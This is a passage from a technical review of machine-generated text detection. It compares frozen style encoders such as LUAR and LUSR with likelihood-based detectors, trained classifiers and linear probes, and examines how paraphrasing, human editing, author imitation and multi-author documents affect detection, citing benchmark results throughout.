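There is little sign so far that newer models vary their style enough to break up the clusters, though in principle they could. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to say. Across 400 authors, the results often reverted to a generic tone, particularly for blogs and forum posts, and giving the models more samples helped only a little.

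In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked each of six more recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and GPT-5.2, to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, and encoded the results with a frozen LUAR. Most of the models' texts occupied regions of the embedding space largely separate from those of the reviewers they imitated. This is encouraging for detectors, but the researchers had picked reviewers with unusually consistent styles, and more varied human writing might overlap more with the models' regions.

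The clusters could also become less useful as human writing changes. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the complexity of writing on online platforms became markedly less varied after the launch of ChatGPT, and that this variation kept falling as people used language models more. If people let chatbots polish their texts or pick up their habits, more human writing will lie near the machine centroids. A threshold chosen with human essays from 2020 could then produce more false positives than expected.

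### Naming the model

A detector with one centroid per model can also guess which model wrote a text, by choosing the centroid with the highest similarity:

model(q) = the j for which cos(cⱼ, f(q)) is highest

In the earlier example, the detector attributes the second essay to the second chatbot, with a similarity of 0.80 against 0.48. As in authorship attribution, the detector must also be able to return "none of these", for example by requiring a minimum similarity, in case a person or an unlisted model wrote the text.

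Identifying which model wrote a text requires more than detecting that a machine wrote it. If all chatbots had exactly the same style, a detector could separate their text from human writing perfectly but couldn't identify which chatbot wrote it. The scores for several targets don't show whether the detector can identify the source, because they count a text as detected even if it resembles the wrong model's centroid.

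Much of the evidence from frozen encoders comes from plots. In 2024, Rivera Soto and colleagues showed that LUAR's vectors for Reddit-style texts group by language model when plotted in two dimensions, while semantic vectors overlap much more. They did not report how accurately the vectors identify the model. Wegmann and colleagues' plot separates Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's and rules out topic as the explanation, but it compares only two models, and such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

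Reinhart and colleagues do report accuracy, but for a trained classifier that uses grammatical features instead of a frozen encoder. It chose the right source out of seven (six models and the human authors) 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It mostly confused two sizes of the same model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. It mistook 4.2% of machine texts for human and 9.8% of human texts for machine. A model's family therefore seems much easier to recognise than its exact version.

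A linguist writing in Scientific American in 2025 described ChatGPT and Gemini as having different idiolects, and noted that these may change with each update. If an update changes a chatbot's writing habits, its stored centroid will match new texts less well, and the closest match may become a different model. Replacing the centroid takes only a few prompts to generate a new support set, but someone has to notice that the model has changed.

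Models can also acquire each other's style through *distillation*, a common practice in which developers train a student model on a teacher's output. Wegmann and colleagues examined two versions of Qwen, one trained on Gemini's reasoning and the other on DeepSeek's. They had both students solve 270 mathematics problems and plotted the style vectors of their reasoning with those of the teachers. Each student was closer to its own teacher than to the other one, although the teachers had worked on different problems. In the semantic plot, the groups overlapped. A text that matches Gemini's centroid may therefore come from Gemini or from a model trained on its output, and an investigator can't tell which from the similarity score alone.

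## How frozen style encoders compare with other detectors

A detector based on style vectors needs examples of machine-written text, and a user who suspects that an unfamiliar model wrote something may not have any. Other detectors rely on a language model's word probabilities or internal activations, or on a large collection of labelled text. These methods have different drawbacks, and which detector does best depends heavily on the test.

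### How the other detectors work

*Likelihood statistics* measure how predictable a text is to a language model, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity, one such statistic, is the inverse of the geometric average of these probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely tokens. Language models tend to choose probable words, so their text should have low perplexity. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark study, found that modern models' output has lower perplexity than human writing. Treating lower perplexity as a sign of machine text gave an AUROC of about 0.91.

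Perplexity also depends on the subject, because a text about pruning juniper roots is less predictable than one about the weather, whoever wrote it. Binoculars, a widely used detector, corrects for this by dividing the perplexity by a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one language model's predictions are under another. Fast-DetectGPT samples alternative tokens for each position and checks whether the actual tokens are clearly more probable than them. Both methods work without examples of machine-written text, though someone still has to choose a threshold. But they usually run language models with billions of parameters on every text, whereas LUAR has 82 million.

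*Trained classifiers* learn from texts labelled as human or machine-written. Training adjusts all the weights of a model such as RoBERTa or Longformer to predict the label. The user then needs no examples, and the classifier runs quickly. However, developers have to collect the labelled texts, sometimes hundreds of thousands. When new language models appear, developers may also have to retrain the classifier, whereas a style detector needs only a new centroid.

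*Linear probes* can detect machine-written text as well as linguistic features. Here they read a language model's activations, the vectors it computes internally at each layer. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, used Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. Their main method works as follows:

1. Run the text through Llama and keep the last token's vector of 4,096 numbers from each layer.
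2. Reduce each vector to 100 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training texts vary most.
3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression that separates human from machine texts, and scale its weights to length 1. The resulting vector v points from human towards machine writing.
4. Score a new text by how far its vectors h extend in these directions, averaged over the layers:

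score = (h₁·v₁ + h₂·v₂ + … + h₃₂·v₃₂) / 32

A probe needs both human-written and machine-written examples, but 10 to 100 are enough to get close to its best performance. It also needs a language model whose activations are accessible. That model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text, so a probe on Llama's activations can detect text by GPT-4.

Quaremba and colleagues also found that machine-written texts occupy a narrower region of Llama's activation space than human-written texts and vary in fewer directions. This is better evidence that machine-written texts cluster naturally than the distances Zeng and colleagues measured, because nobody had trained Llama to separate the two groups.

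The next table shows how well the probes work on unfamiliar material. The probe and a fully trained RoBERTa each learned from one part of a benchmark and were tested on the others. Binoculars involves no training. The figures are AUROCs, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the parts of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What changes between training and test | Probe | RoBERTa | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
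| DetectRL | Kind of text | 97.4 | 85.3 | 92.9 |
| MultiSocial | Language | 89.5 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| RAID | Language model | 97.0 | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| TSM-Bench | Writing task | 89.2 | 78.8 | 55.8 |

The probe performs best in every comparison, and its lead is largest when the language or the writing task changes. Binoculars performs close to chance on *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), where language models do realistic Wikipedia editing tasks, such as summarising an article or making a biased sentence neutral. A model with a narrow task and a source to follow writes more like a human editor. Detectors were 10% to 40% less accurate on such text than on earlier benchmarks.

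Quaremba and colleagues compared their probes with 16 detectors, but none was a style encoder, so these results don't show whether a probe is better than a style encoder. Quaremba and colleagues also used the full AUROC instead of AUROC(1).

### Nearest neighbours on MAGE

MAGE, which contains human texts from ten sources and texts by 27 language models, allows a more direct comparison. In their 2026 paper on LUSR, Rivera Soto and colleagues used MAGE to test nearest-neighbour detectors with five frozen style encoders. The last column gives the average share of machine texts caught at false-positive rates up to 1%, calculated from AUROC(1).

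| Detector | Type | AUROC(1) | Share caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Trained classifier | 81 | 62 |
| LUSR | Nearest neighbours | 73 | 46 |
| StyleDistance | Nearest neighbours | 66 | 32 |
| LUAR | Nearest neighbours | 65 | 30 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood | 63 | 26 |
| MSR | Nearest neighbours | 60 | 20 |
| CISR | Nearest neighbours | 58 | 16 |
| Binoculars | Likelihood | 54 | 8 |

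The nearest-neighbour detectors store all the labelled texts that Longformer learned from, not just a handful. But Longformer could adjust its weights to suit the task, which put it eight points ahead of LUSR, the best frozen encoder, and at least 15 ahead of the others.

All five style encoders beat Binoculars, and three beat Fast-DetectGPT. The comparison favors the encoders, though, because the two likelihood methods had no examples from MAGE to learn from.

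Removing topic from the vectors doesn't seem to help consistently. StyleDistance and CISR both limit content, but one is just ahead of LUAR and the other well behind. LUAR may be at a disadvantage in this comparison. The paper describes averaging the token vectors for every encoder, and doing this literally for LUAR would skip the attention and final layers that its training depends on.

The ranking changes on M4, the collection used in the tests with one or five examples. Longformer drops to 58 there, while Binoculars rises to 69 and Fast-DetectGPT scores 65, so Longformer's performance seems largely specific to the sources and models in MAGE. LUSR also scores 69 with a single example. Its score of 96 with five examples probably involves judging five new texts together, so it isn't comparable with the other scores.

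Such reversals are common. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, evaluated 15 existing detectors and seven they trained themselves. The rankings varied greatly with the test set and the measure, and no system did best throughout. *Detecting the Machine* likewise found no detector that handled new language models and new kinds of text at the same time. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector, including LUSR, will do well elsewhere.

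### A one-class detector built on LUSR

Rivera Soto and colleagues also wanted a detector that works when the user has no examples. They adapted a method from Zeng and colleagues that treats machine-written text as the normal case and human text as the exception. The method, deep support vector data description (DeepSVDD), trains a network to place machine-written texts near one point and classifies any text far from that point as human.

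The detector adds a small network φ on top of the LUSR encoder f. Before training, it uses the vectors of MAGE's machine-written training texts to choose a centre c, which then stays fixed. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_DSVDD + L_InfoNCE

L_DSVDD = (1/N) × [‖φ(f(x₁)) − c‖² + … + ‖φ(f(x_N)) − c‖²]

Here x₁ to x_N are machine-written texts. If there are two, at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 from the centre c, the first loss is (0.01 + 0.09)/2, or 0.05. The network could reduce this loss to zero by mapping every text to c, including human ones, but it would then detect nothing. The second loss, a contrastive loss of the kind used to train LUAR, prevents this by treating machine-written texts as matches for each other and human texts as non-matches.

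The detector scores 78 on MAGE, three points below Longformer and five above nearest neighbours on frozen LUSR vectors. Training changes nearly all of LUSR's weights using MAGE's labels, so the encoder is no longer frozen and the detector is no longer non-parametric. The detector keeps only the last step of the centroid method, measuring the distance to a point. The paper calls it "zero-shot" because the user supplies no examples. Training also uses human texts, so "one-class" is slightly inaccurate.

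Rivera Soto and colleagues then compared it with Longformer on material that wasn't in the training data. They used full AUROCs because the paper that introduced MAGE and its Longformer classifier didn't report AUROC(1), so these figures can't be compared with the 78 and 81 above.

| Test | LUSR with DeepSVDD | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| New language models | 97 | 93 |
| New kinds of text | 91 | 95 |

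The researchers suggest that style varies less from model to model than the features Longformer uses. This fits the evidence that chatbots share a dense, noun-heavy style. A detector that has learned this style should recognise it in a new model's text, but could misclassify human writing in a genre that resembles it. New models appear much more often than new genres, so the advantage on new models may be the more useful one.

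It isn't clear, however, that the better results are due to LUSR. The two detectors differ in their training objective as well as their encoder, and Zeng and colleagues had already used this objective with an ordinary RoBERTa. The paper doesn't report how the same detector performs on the same two tests when trained from RoBERTa, LUSR's own starting point, and that comparison is needed to isolate the contribution of style.

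### Classifiers on top of style vectors

One option is to freeze the style encoder and train only a classifier on its vectors. In *Evaluating Style Embeddings for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2026) tested combinations of public style encoders and classifiers on MGTBench. They report that the approach matches or exceeds the state of the art and works well across text types and language models.

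This is encouraging, but beating the state of the art on MGTBench is less demanding than it sounds. *MGTBench* (2023) includes eight detectors based on statistics such as word probabilities and five based on trained models. Its standard measures are accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the full AUROC, none of which focuses on low false-positive rates. On MAGE, where the measure used does focus on them, the best frozen style encoder was still well behind a trained classifier.

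The claim about new language models also contrasts with the 2024 experiment by Rivera Soto and colleagues. They trained a classifier on frozen LUAR vectors, using text from GPT-2 and OPT, and it did little better than guessing on text from newer models. Training on text from a wider range of models would be a natural remedy.

Kandula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BBN-U.Oregon's ALERT system at GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, describe ALERT, a competition entry from January 2025 that combines two style encoders. They trained one with hard positives and hard negatives so that it would work across genres. The other captures contrasts in meaning and vocabulary as well as authorship. On the RAID benchmark, ALERT caught 91.8% of machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 82.6% when the texts had been altered to fool detectors.

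This shows that authorship encoders can support a strong detector on a large and varied benchmark. But the 5% false-positive rate is five times the highest rate that AUROC(1) covers, and ALERT's results don't show how much machine-written text it would detect at a stricter threshold.

### Style and likelihood together

Style vectors and word probabilities could be two ways of measuring the same thing, in which case combining them would add little. Khan and Andrews (2026), in *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*, tested this on RAID, with 32 human and 32 machine-written examples. They described each text in three ways:

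- *Style:* distances from its LUAR vector to a human centroid and a machine centroid.
- *Likelihood:* the Fast-DetectGPT score and LogRank, which measures how high each token ranks among a language model's predictions.
- *Structure:* eight simple statistics, including the numbers of tokens and sentences.

A separate Gaussian process turns each description into a probability that a machine wrote the text. This classifier compares a new text with its stored examples, and the probability moves towards 50% when the text is unlike any of them. A logistic regression then combines the three probabilities.

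| Description | AUROC(1) | Share caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 77.3 | 55 |
| Style | 68.5 | 37 |
| Structure | 66.3 | 33 |
| All three | 88.4 | 77 |

Combining the three descriptions catches far more than any one of them alone, so they evidently make different mistakes. This is a good reason to use style vectors even where they aren't the best detector. Likelihood does better than style here, unlike on MAGE, where LUAR scored slightly higher than Fast-DetectGPT. One possible reason is that the likelihood scores now have labelled examples too.

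Structural features such as token and sentence counts capture very little of how a person writes, yet they perform almost as well as LUAR, so human and machine texts in RAID probably differ in length or layout. A style encoder may get some of its score from these differences too.

Khan and Andrews also fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights on the same few dozen examples. It scored 92.5 on news, about the same as the combined detector's 93.0, but on Reddit posts it scored 71.1 and the combined detector scored 77.5. RoBERTa's results also varied more with the choice of examples.

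### A general language model does better on STEB

On *STEB*, the style benchmark, the model that best detects ordinary machine-written text has no training in style, which is the most awkward result for style encoders. The table gives the scores Rivera Soto and colleagues report for the benchmark's standard datasets and for three datasets of texts altered to evade detection.

| Encoder | Type | Standard | Altered |
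|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | General language model | 36.0 | 100.0 |
| StyleDistance | Style | 30.1 | 70.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | General language model | 29.6 | 99.2 |
| LUAR-MUD | Style | 28.2 | 75.0 |
| LUAR-CRUD | Style | 25.2 | 72.6 |
| STAR | Style | 22.8 | 100.0 |
| CISR | Style | 22.8 | 64.3 |
| MSR | Style | 17.4 | 0.1 |
| E5-large | Semantic | 9.5 | 0.2 |

DeBERTa-v3-large beats every style encoder on the standard datasets. On the altered texts it ties with STAR.

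These scores aren't AUROCs. They are V-measures, which assess how well an automatic grouping of the vectors matches the true sources. The V-measure combines homogeneity h, which is highest when each group contains texts from only one source, with completeness c, which is highest when all the texts from a source are in one group:

V = 2hc / (h + c)

V-measure is 100 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for one unrelated to the sources. The standard datasets label each language model separately, so MAGE has 28 sources, including the human authors. An encoder that put all the human texts in one group but scattered each model's texts evenly over the other 27 would separate human from machine text perfectly, yet its V-measure in a large sample would be only about 5. DeBERTa's lead on the standard datasets therefore largely reflects how well it tells language models apart.

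The altered datasets have only two labels, human and machine, so they are closer to ordinary detection. But the grouping uses no labels and depends on whatever differs most between the vectors. If they differ most by topic or length, the score can be near zero even though the vectors contain useful information. MSR scores 0.1 here but does better than guessing on MAGE, where its neighbours have labels.

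Rivera Soto and colleagues explain DeBERTa's success by its original training. A small language model replaces some of the words in a text, and DeBERTa learns to spot the replacements. Given "I repotted the old cactus on Sunday", for example, it might have to work out that "cactus" has replaced "juniper". They point out that this amounts to detecting machine-written text at the level of single words, and that it predates ChatGPT. *M4* (2023) had made a similar point about ELECTRA, an earlier model with the same kind of training, calling it a better match for detection.

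The explanation is plausible but incomplete. DeBERTa-v3-base was also trained to spot replaced words, yet it scores slightly below StyleDistance on the standard datasets. STAR gets a perfect score on the altered texts without that training. Those texts come from DetectRL, which may be easy. In Quaremba and colleagues' experiments, a RoBERTa classifier had an AUROC above 99.9 on every part of DetectRL after training on the same kind of text.

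A fairer comparison would be to run nearest neighbours on frozen DeBERTa vectors in the MAGE test and score the results by AUROC(1). Rivera Soto and colleagues didn't include DeBERTa in their comparison on MAGE, so a general language model could beat LUSR there too.

### What a frozen style baseline is good for

Frozen style vectors make sense for someone with a few examples from a new model, little computing power and no access to a large language model's activations. Another detector is a better choice when there is plenty of labelled text of the right kind.

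Frozen style encoders also provide a baseline for people who build other detectors. Anyone with labelled training texts can encode them once with LUSR and classify new texts by nearest neighbours, which requires no training. There is little reason to prefer a new classifier that can't beat this baseline on the same test. The baseline on MAGE is 73, which Longformer and the one-class detector beat but Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT don't.

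The baseline can also help show whether a classifier has learned more than style. Longformer's eight-point lead over LUSR must come from something the nearest-neighbour comparison misses, which could be a real sign of machine writing or an accident of the dataset, such as its formatting or text length. If the lead disappears when both detectors are run on a dataset from another source, it was probably an accident. Longformer's poor score on M4 suggests this, although Rivera Soto and colleagues didn't run the nearest-neighbour detectors there. Quaremba and colleagues found a similar problem on Wikipedia, where classifiers trained on generic machine text had learned superficial quirks that didn't help them detect realistic edits.

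A classifier that only matches the baseline may have learned only style, or it may have learned something different that is equally useful. One can check whether the two detectors miss the same texts. If they miss different ones, combining them should improve the result, as it did for Khan and Andrews.

Comparing a mediocre classifier with a weak encoder can make the classifier look good. On MAGE, the baseline score would be 58 with CISR but 73 with LUSR. A semantic encoder and a few simple counts are also worth including in the comparison. If a classifier beats LUSR by no more than the counts would explain, it has probably learned how long chatbots' answers are.

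## Paraphrased, edited and imitated text

Most of the detection tests so far used text that a language model had written alone and in its usual style. In practice, another model may have paraphrased the text, or a person may have edited it. Someone may have asked the model to imitate a particular person, or the document may mix the work of several authors. Each case should change the style vector differently, so a method that works on one can fail on another.

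### Paraphrase by another model

When a machine paraphrases a text written by another model, it keeps the meaning and changes the wording, so the text's style vector should move away from the original model's other texts. It should land near the paraphraser's other output rather than among human texts, because the new wording also comes from a machine. A detector may therefore miss the text if it has only the original model's centroid, but should catch it if it also has a centroid for paraphrases.

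Rivera Soto and colleagues tested two detectors in their paper on LUSR. One had a support set of original outputs only. The other also had a support set of paraphrases, and used the higher of a text's similarities to the two sets. A separate model paraphrased some of the machine texts that the detectors had to find, for example 20% or 80% of them.

Every encoder did worse as the share of paraphrases rose. But with the second support set, LUSR's AUROC(1) stayed above 90 even when most of the machine texts were paraphrases, compared with 96 in the main test, which had no paraphrases. LUSR also beat the Reddit version of LUAR at every share of paraphrases, with or without the second support set.

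These scores cover a mixture of originals and paraphrases, but they put a lower limit on how well the detector does on paraphrases alone. At any false-positive rate, the share of machine texts caught is a weighted average of the shares for originals and paraphrases. The same is therefore true of AUROC(1). If p is the share of paraphrases, then

score = (1 − p) × (score on originals) + p × (score on paraphrases)

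Suppose the score is 90 when p is 0.8. Even if the detector were perfect on originals, it would have to score (90 − 0.2 × 100)/0.8 = 87.5 on paraphrases. That means catching about 75% of them on average at false-positive rates up to 1%.

This is slightly surprising, because LUSR is trained to treat as style whatever a paraphrase changes, so one might expect paraphrasing to move its vectors further than LUAR's. Perhaps it does, but a large move does little harm if the detector has examples whose vectors are near those of the paraphrases.

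Those examples came from the same paraphraser as the test texts, an advantage a detector may not have in practice. Examples from one paraphraser may help detect text from another if both produce the usual machine style, but this experiment doesn't test that. A match with the paraphrase centroid is also weak evidence of who wrote the original. A student who runs their own essay through a paraphraser could get the same result as one who paraphrases a chatbot's essay.

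### Editing by a person

When a person edits a model's draft, its style vector should move from the model's region towards that person's. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, from April 2026, measured how far it moves. The study recruited 100 people online and analysed the 81 who finished it and edited at least one draft. Each participant chose six kinds of personal writing from a list of eight that included wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They wrote two of the six unaided. For each of the other four, they gave details to OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote a draft, and then spent at least two minutes making it sound like themselves.

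The study tested six encoders on the unaided texts, then chose LUAR and compared its vectors by cosine similarity. Given one text by a participant, LUAR picked out that person's other text among 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with 28% for CISR and 25% for StyleDistance. LUAR's accuracy is far above chance but too low to identify these writers reliably.

| Average similarity to | Before editing | After editing |
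|---|---|---|
| The editor's own unaided writing | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| The model's drafts | 0.73 | 0.69 |

(These averages are for the tasks in which participants gave personal style the highest importance, about four in five.)

Editing reduced the gap between the two similarities by about two-fifths, from 0.22 to 0.13, but the edited texts were still clearly closer to the model's style than to the editor's. The unaided texts came from different tasks, which probably lowers their similarity to the edited ones. However, the model drafts used for comparison came from the same tasks as the unaided texts, so the mismatch doesn't explain why the edited texts were closer to the model's style. Repeating the analysis with CISR gave the same conclusions and a larger remaining gap.

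The effect of editing depended on how much of the text the participant changed. One participant changed about a third of the words in an apology, and its similarity to the participant's own writing rose by 0.20. Pangram, a commercial detector, rated the apology as almost certainly machine-written before the edits and almost certainly human-written after them. Another participant changed 9% of the words in a set of wedding vows, and their similarity to that participant's own writing fell slightly.

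The edits also moved each text further towards the editor's own writing than towards other participants' writing, so people weren't just making the drafts sound generally human. One participant added two lines containing a typing error and two commas without a space after them. The text's similarity to that person's unaided writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80, but only to 0.70 once the researchers corrected these slips. The participant had also left out the space after every comma in their unaided writing, which is a real habit but perhaps not what most people mean by personal style.

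Participants left many signs of the model in place. They removed only 23% of the em dashes, which many people now associate with chatbots. They hardly ever removed words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were much more common in the drafts than in unaided writing.

These remaining signs create a problem for authorship verification. On average, an edited text was closer to other people's edited texts than to its editor's unaided writing. Two letters that different people edited from a chatbot's drafts could therefore look like the work of one author. An edited letter could also look unlike its editor's older letters.

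The writers rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as their unaided ones, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with LUAR's similarity scores. The study doesn't settle whether the writers overlooked traces of the model or LUAR responds to features that they don't consider part of their style.

It also doesn't report how many edited drafts a centroid detector would catch at a fixed false-positive rate. Similarity to the model's drafts fell by only 0.04 on average, so the detector would probably still flag many of them, but this depends on the threshold.

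### Imitating a person

If a model imitated someone perfectly, the vector of its text would lie among the vectors of that person's own texts. A verification system would accept the text as theirs, and a detector would probably classify it as human-written. Most models in the published tests fell far short of this.

In Gupta and Ishihara's study of Amazon reviewers, two reviews by the same person had an average LUAR cosine distance of 0.197, and two by different people averaged 0.371. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pair. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations had an average distance of 0.300 from the target's reviews, and 32.5% of them fell below the threshold. The other five models averaged between 0.38 and 0.49, which is further from the target than a different reviewer would be on average. Between 0% and 2.5% of each model's imitations fell below the threshold.

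Gemini led, but it also copied extensively. In each of two sets of 200 imitations, about 700 sentences exactly matched sentences in the target's reviews. Comparing one half of each person's reviews with the other half gave only 58 exact matches across all 100 reviewers. Copied sentences bring the vectors closer, but anyone who has the originals can find the copying with a text search.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) found much the same for emails, text messages and tweets. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o imitate private individuals and tested the imitations with six verification methods, including LUAR and STAR. The methods rejected most of the imitations. LUAR and STAR rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people.

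On emails by employees of the energy company Enron, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for genuine emails by other people. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR correctly rejected at most 59% of the genuine emails (1.69 × 59% ≈ 100%), so it was evidently not very good at telling these employees apart.

Zeng and Nini suggest that the two encoders partly act as detectors of machine text. People tend to repeat favourite words, and GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the targets' own writing. If they are right, a rejected imitation shows that the text is unlike the target's writing, but not that the encoder has learned what is distinctive about the target. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* found that people use a larger vocabulary than models do, but it compared whole collections, and many people together can be more varied than a model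 even if each of them is more repetitive.

The results of Wang and colleagues, who had language models imitate 400 ordinary authors, seem to contradict this at first. The table gives the percentage of imitations that their verification models accepted as the imitated author's work.

| Kind of text | With five samples of the author's writing | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97 | 93–94 |
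| Emails | 96–97 | 85–86 |
| Reddit | 50–66 | 49–57 |
| Blogs | 17–21 | 8–10 |

(The ranges cover six models with samples and four without.)

The high acceptance rates are weak evidence of imitation. A model given no samples of a journalist's writing still passed as that journalist more than 93% of the time (right-hand column). Each model received a summary of a real text by the author, and the verification models compared its output with that same text, so shared content can explain most of the success on news and emails. On blogs, the samples roughly doubled the acceptance rate, but about four in five imitations still failed.

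An imitation that doesn't pass as the target's work can still evade a detector of machine text. The commercial detector GPTZero classified 2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails as human when the model had no writing samples, and 54% when it had five. The 54% was the highest rate for any combination of model and text type that Wang and colleagues tested with GPTZero. All the models in these three studies are at least a generation behind the current ones, which may well be better at imitation.

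### Detectors that reverse on imitations

Some detectors do worse than random guessing on imitations of a person's writing. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a benchmark called StyloBench. Its literary part has passages by seven famous authors, including Jane Austen, Plato and Mark Twain, and imitations by three small language models trained on each author's books. Its blog part has 1,000 posts by ordinary people and imitations by four larger models.

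The researchers tested seven detectors that rely on word probabilities and need no training. These are the AUROCs of five of them, multiplied by 100, for one model on each kind of text:

| Detector | ChatGPT, general text | GPT-4o, blogs | Qwen3-4B, literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 99.0 | 57.6 | 8.7 |
| Lastde | 97.5 | 6.7 | 62.6 |
| LogRank | 94.9 | 34.9 | 10.4 |
| Log-likelihood | 93.8 | 41.7 | 9.2 |
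| Entropy | 26.4 | 63.4 | 76.2 |

An AUROC of 8.7 means that Fast-DetectGPT scored the human passage as more machine-like than the imitation in 91% of comparisons. Reversing its scores would detect these imitations very well but ordinary chatbot text very poorly, so a user would have to know which kind of text they had before interpreting the score.

Results also varied by model. Fast-DetectGPT scored 99.5 on blog imitations by Qwen2.5-72B, so an attempt at imitation doesn't always cause trouble.

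Gao and colleagues explain the reversals by a "feature-inversion trap": a feature that is higher in machine text than in human text in general can be lower in imitations than in the originals. To find such a feature, they represented texts by the activations of GPT-2. Let g be the vector of an ordinary machine text minus that of an ordinary human text, and let s be the vector of an imitation minus that of a passage by the author. They looked for the direction w, of length 1, that makes the sum of

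(w · g)(w · s)

over many such pairs as low as possible. A negative product means that the machine text lies on opposite sides of the human text in the two settings.

If g = (1, 0.5) and s = (1, −0.5), the product along the first axis is 1, because the machine text is higher in both general writing and imitation. Along the second axis it is −0.25, because the machine text is higher in general writing but lower in imitation. A detector that relies on the first axis will keep working on imitations, but one that relies on the second will rate them as more human than the human text.

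Across 45 combinations of model and text type, six of the seven detectors did well where machine text lay on one side of human text along w and badly where it lay on the other. The seventh, Entropy, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers then built StyloCheck, which tests a detector on scrambled texts that differ mainly along w and predicts how its performance will change on imitations. They report a correlation of 85% between predicted and actual changes, though across only seven detectors.

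The literary results may have a simpler explanation. Austen's and Twain's works probably appear many times in language models' training data, which would make the originals unusually predictable, and these detectors classify predictable text as machine-written. This is less likely to explain Lastde's reversal on blogs by unknown people.

None of the seven detectors uses a style encoder, so StyloBench doesn't show whether a centroid detector would also reverse. Some loss of accuracy seems likely, because an imitation that moves towards its target also moves away from a centroid of the model's ordinary output. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) found that style-based detection withstands generic rewriting but fails on single texts rewritten towards a specific person's style, and that it recovers when several texts are pooled.

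### Several authors in one document

Style encoders usually learn from single-author texts. The vector of a document with two authors should fall somewhere between theirs and may represent neither well. Suppose the two authors' typical vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder averages over the text. If the first author wrote 80% of the document, its vector is (0.8, 0.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the first author's vector and 0.24 with the second's. The document's vector therefore gives almost no sign that someone else wrote a fifth of it.

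The obvious remedy is to encode smaller pieces and look for a change between them. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, did this with sentences. They retrained an embedding version of Mistral-7B to recognise authors, following LUAR's method. For each pair of neighbouring sentences, a small neural network uses both vectors and their absolute difference to predict whether the author changes. Another version also uses up to seven sentences on each side, because a single sentence often contains little evidence of style. The network learns from labelled documents, so the method is parametric.

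The test documents come from two editions of PAN, a public competition. The 2025 edition uses joined Reddit comments, and the 2026 edition uses fan fiction. In the easy documents, the topic often changes when the author changes. The medium documents stay on a coherent topic, and the hard ones stay on a single topic and have authors with similar styles. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "change" and "no change", so a system can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

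| System | Reddit: easy | Reddit: medium | Reddit: hard | Stories: easy | Stories: medium | Stories: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Mistral before author training | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Mistral after author training | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| The same, with more sentences | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
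| DeBERTa | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa and Mistral, with more sentences | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Training on authorship helps by 0.03 to 0.07 on the medium and hard documents but makes almost no difference on the easy ones, where topic is enough. DeBERTa, which also did well on the *STEB* benchmark without any training in style, beats the Mistral encoder on the hard Reddit documents and loses to it on the medium stories. Combining them gives the best score, or ties for it, in every column. (The scores for stories may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the decision threshold on the same documents.)

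Sung and colleagues suspect that on Reddit the systems partly learn to spot transition words instead of differences in style. That would explain why they do worse on the stories, despite having about ten times as many sentences to learn from. A further test on five genres also gave mixed results. On science and technology forums, DeBERTa scored 0.91 and the Mistral encoder about 0.75, but on instructions DeBERTa scored 0.61 and Mistral 0.69.

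All these documents are artificial combinations of sentences that different people wrote separately, whereas real co-authors revise each other's work and smooth over the joins. An edited chatbot draft is even harder to divide by author, because the author can change in the middle of a sentence, where a system that looks for changes between sentences can't mark the switch. One participant in the editing study, for example, replaced "cozy" with "comfortable". Sung and colleagues also say that machine-written text needs further study, so their scores don't show how well the method would find a chatbot's paragraph in a person's essay.

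## From a similarity score to a claim about who wrote a text

Suppose a student's essay has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a chatbot's centroid. This score is not the probability that the chatbot wrote the essay. To estimate that probability, the teacher would also need to know how often human essays score that high and how many students hand in machine-written work.

### Why a similarity is not a probability

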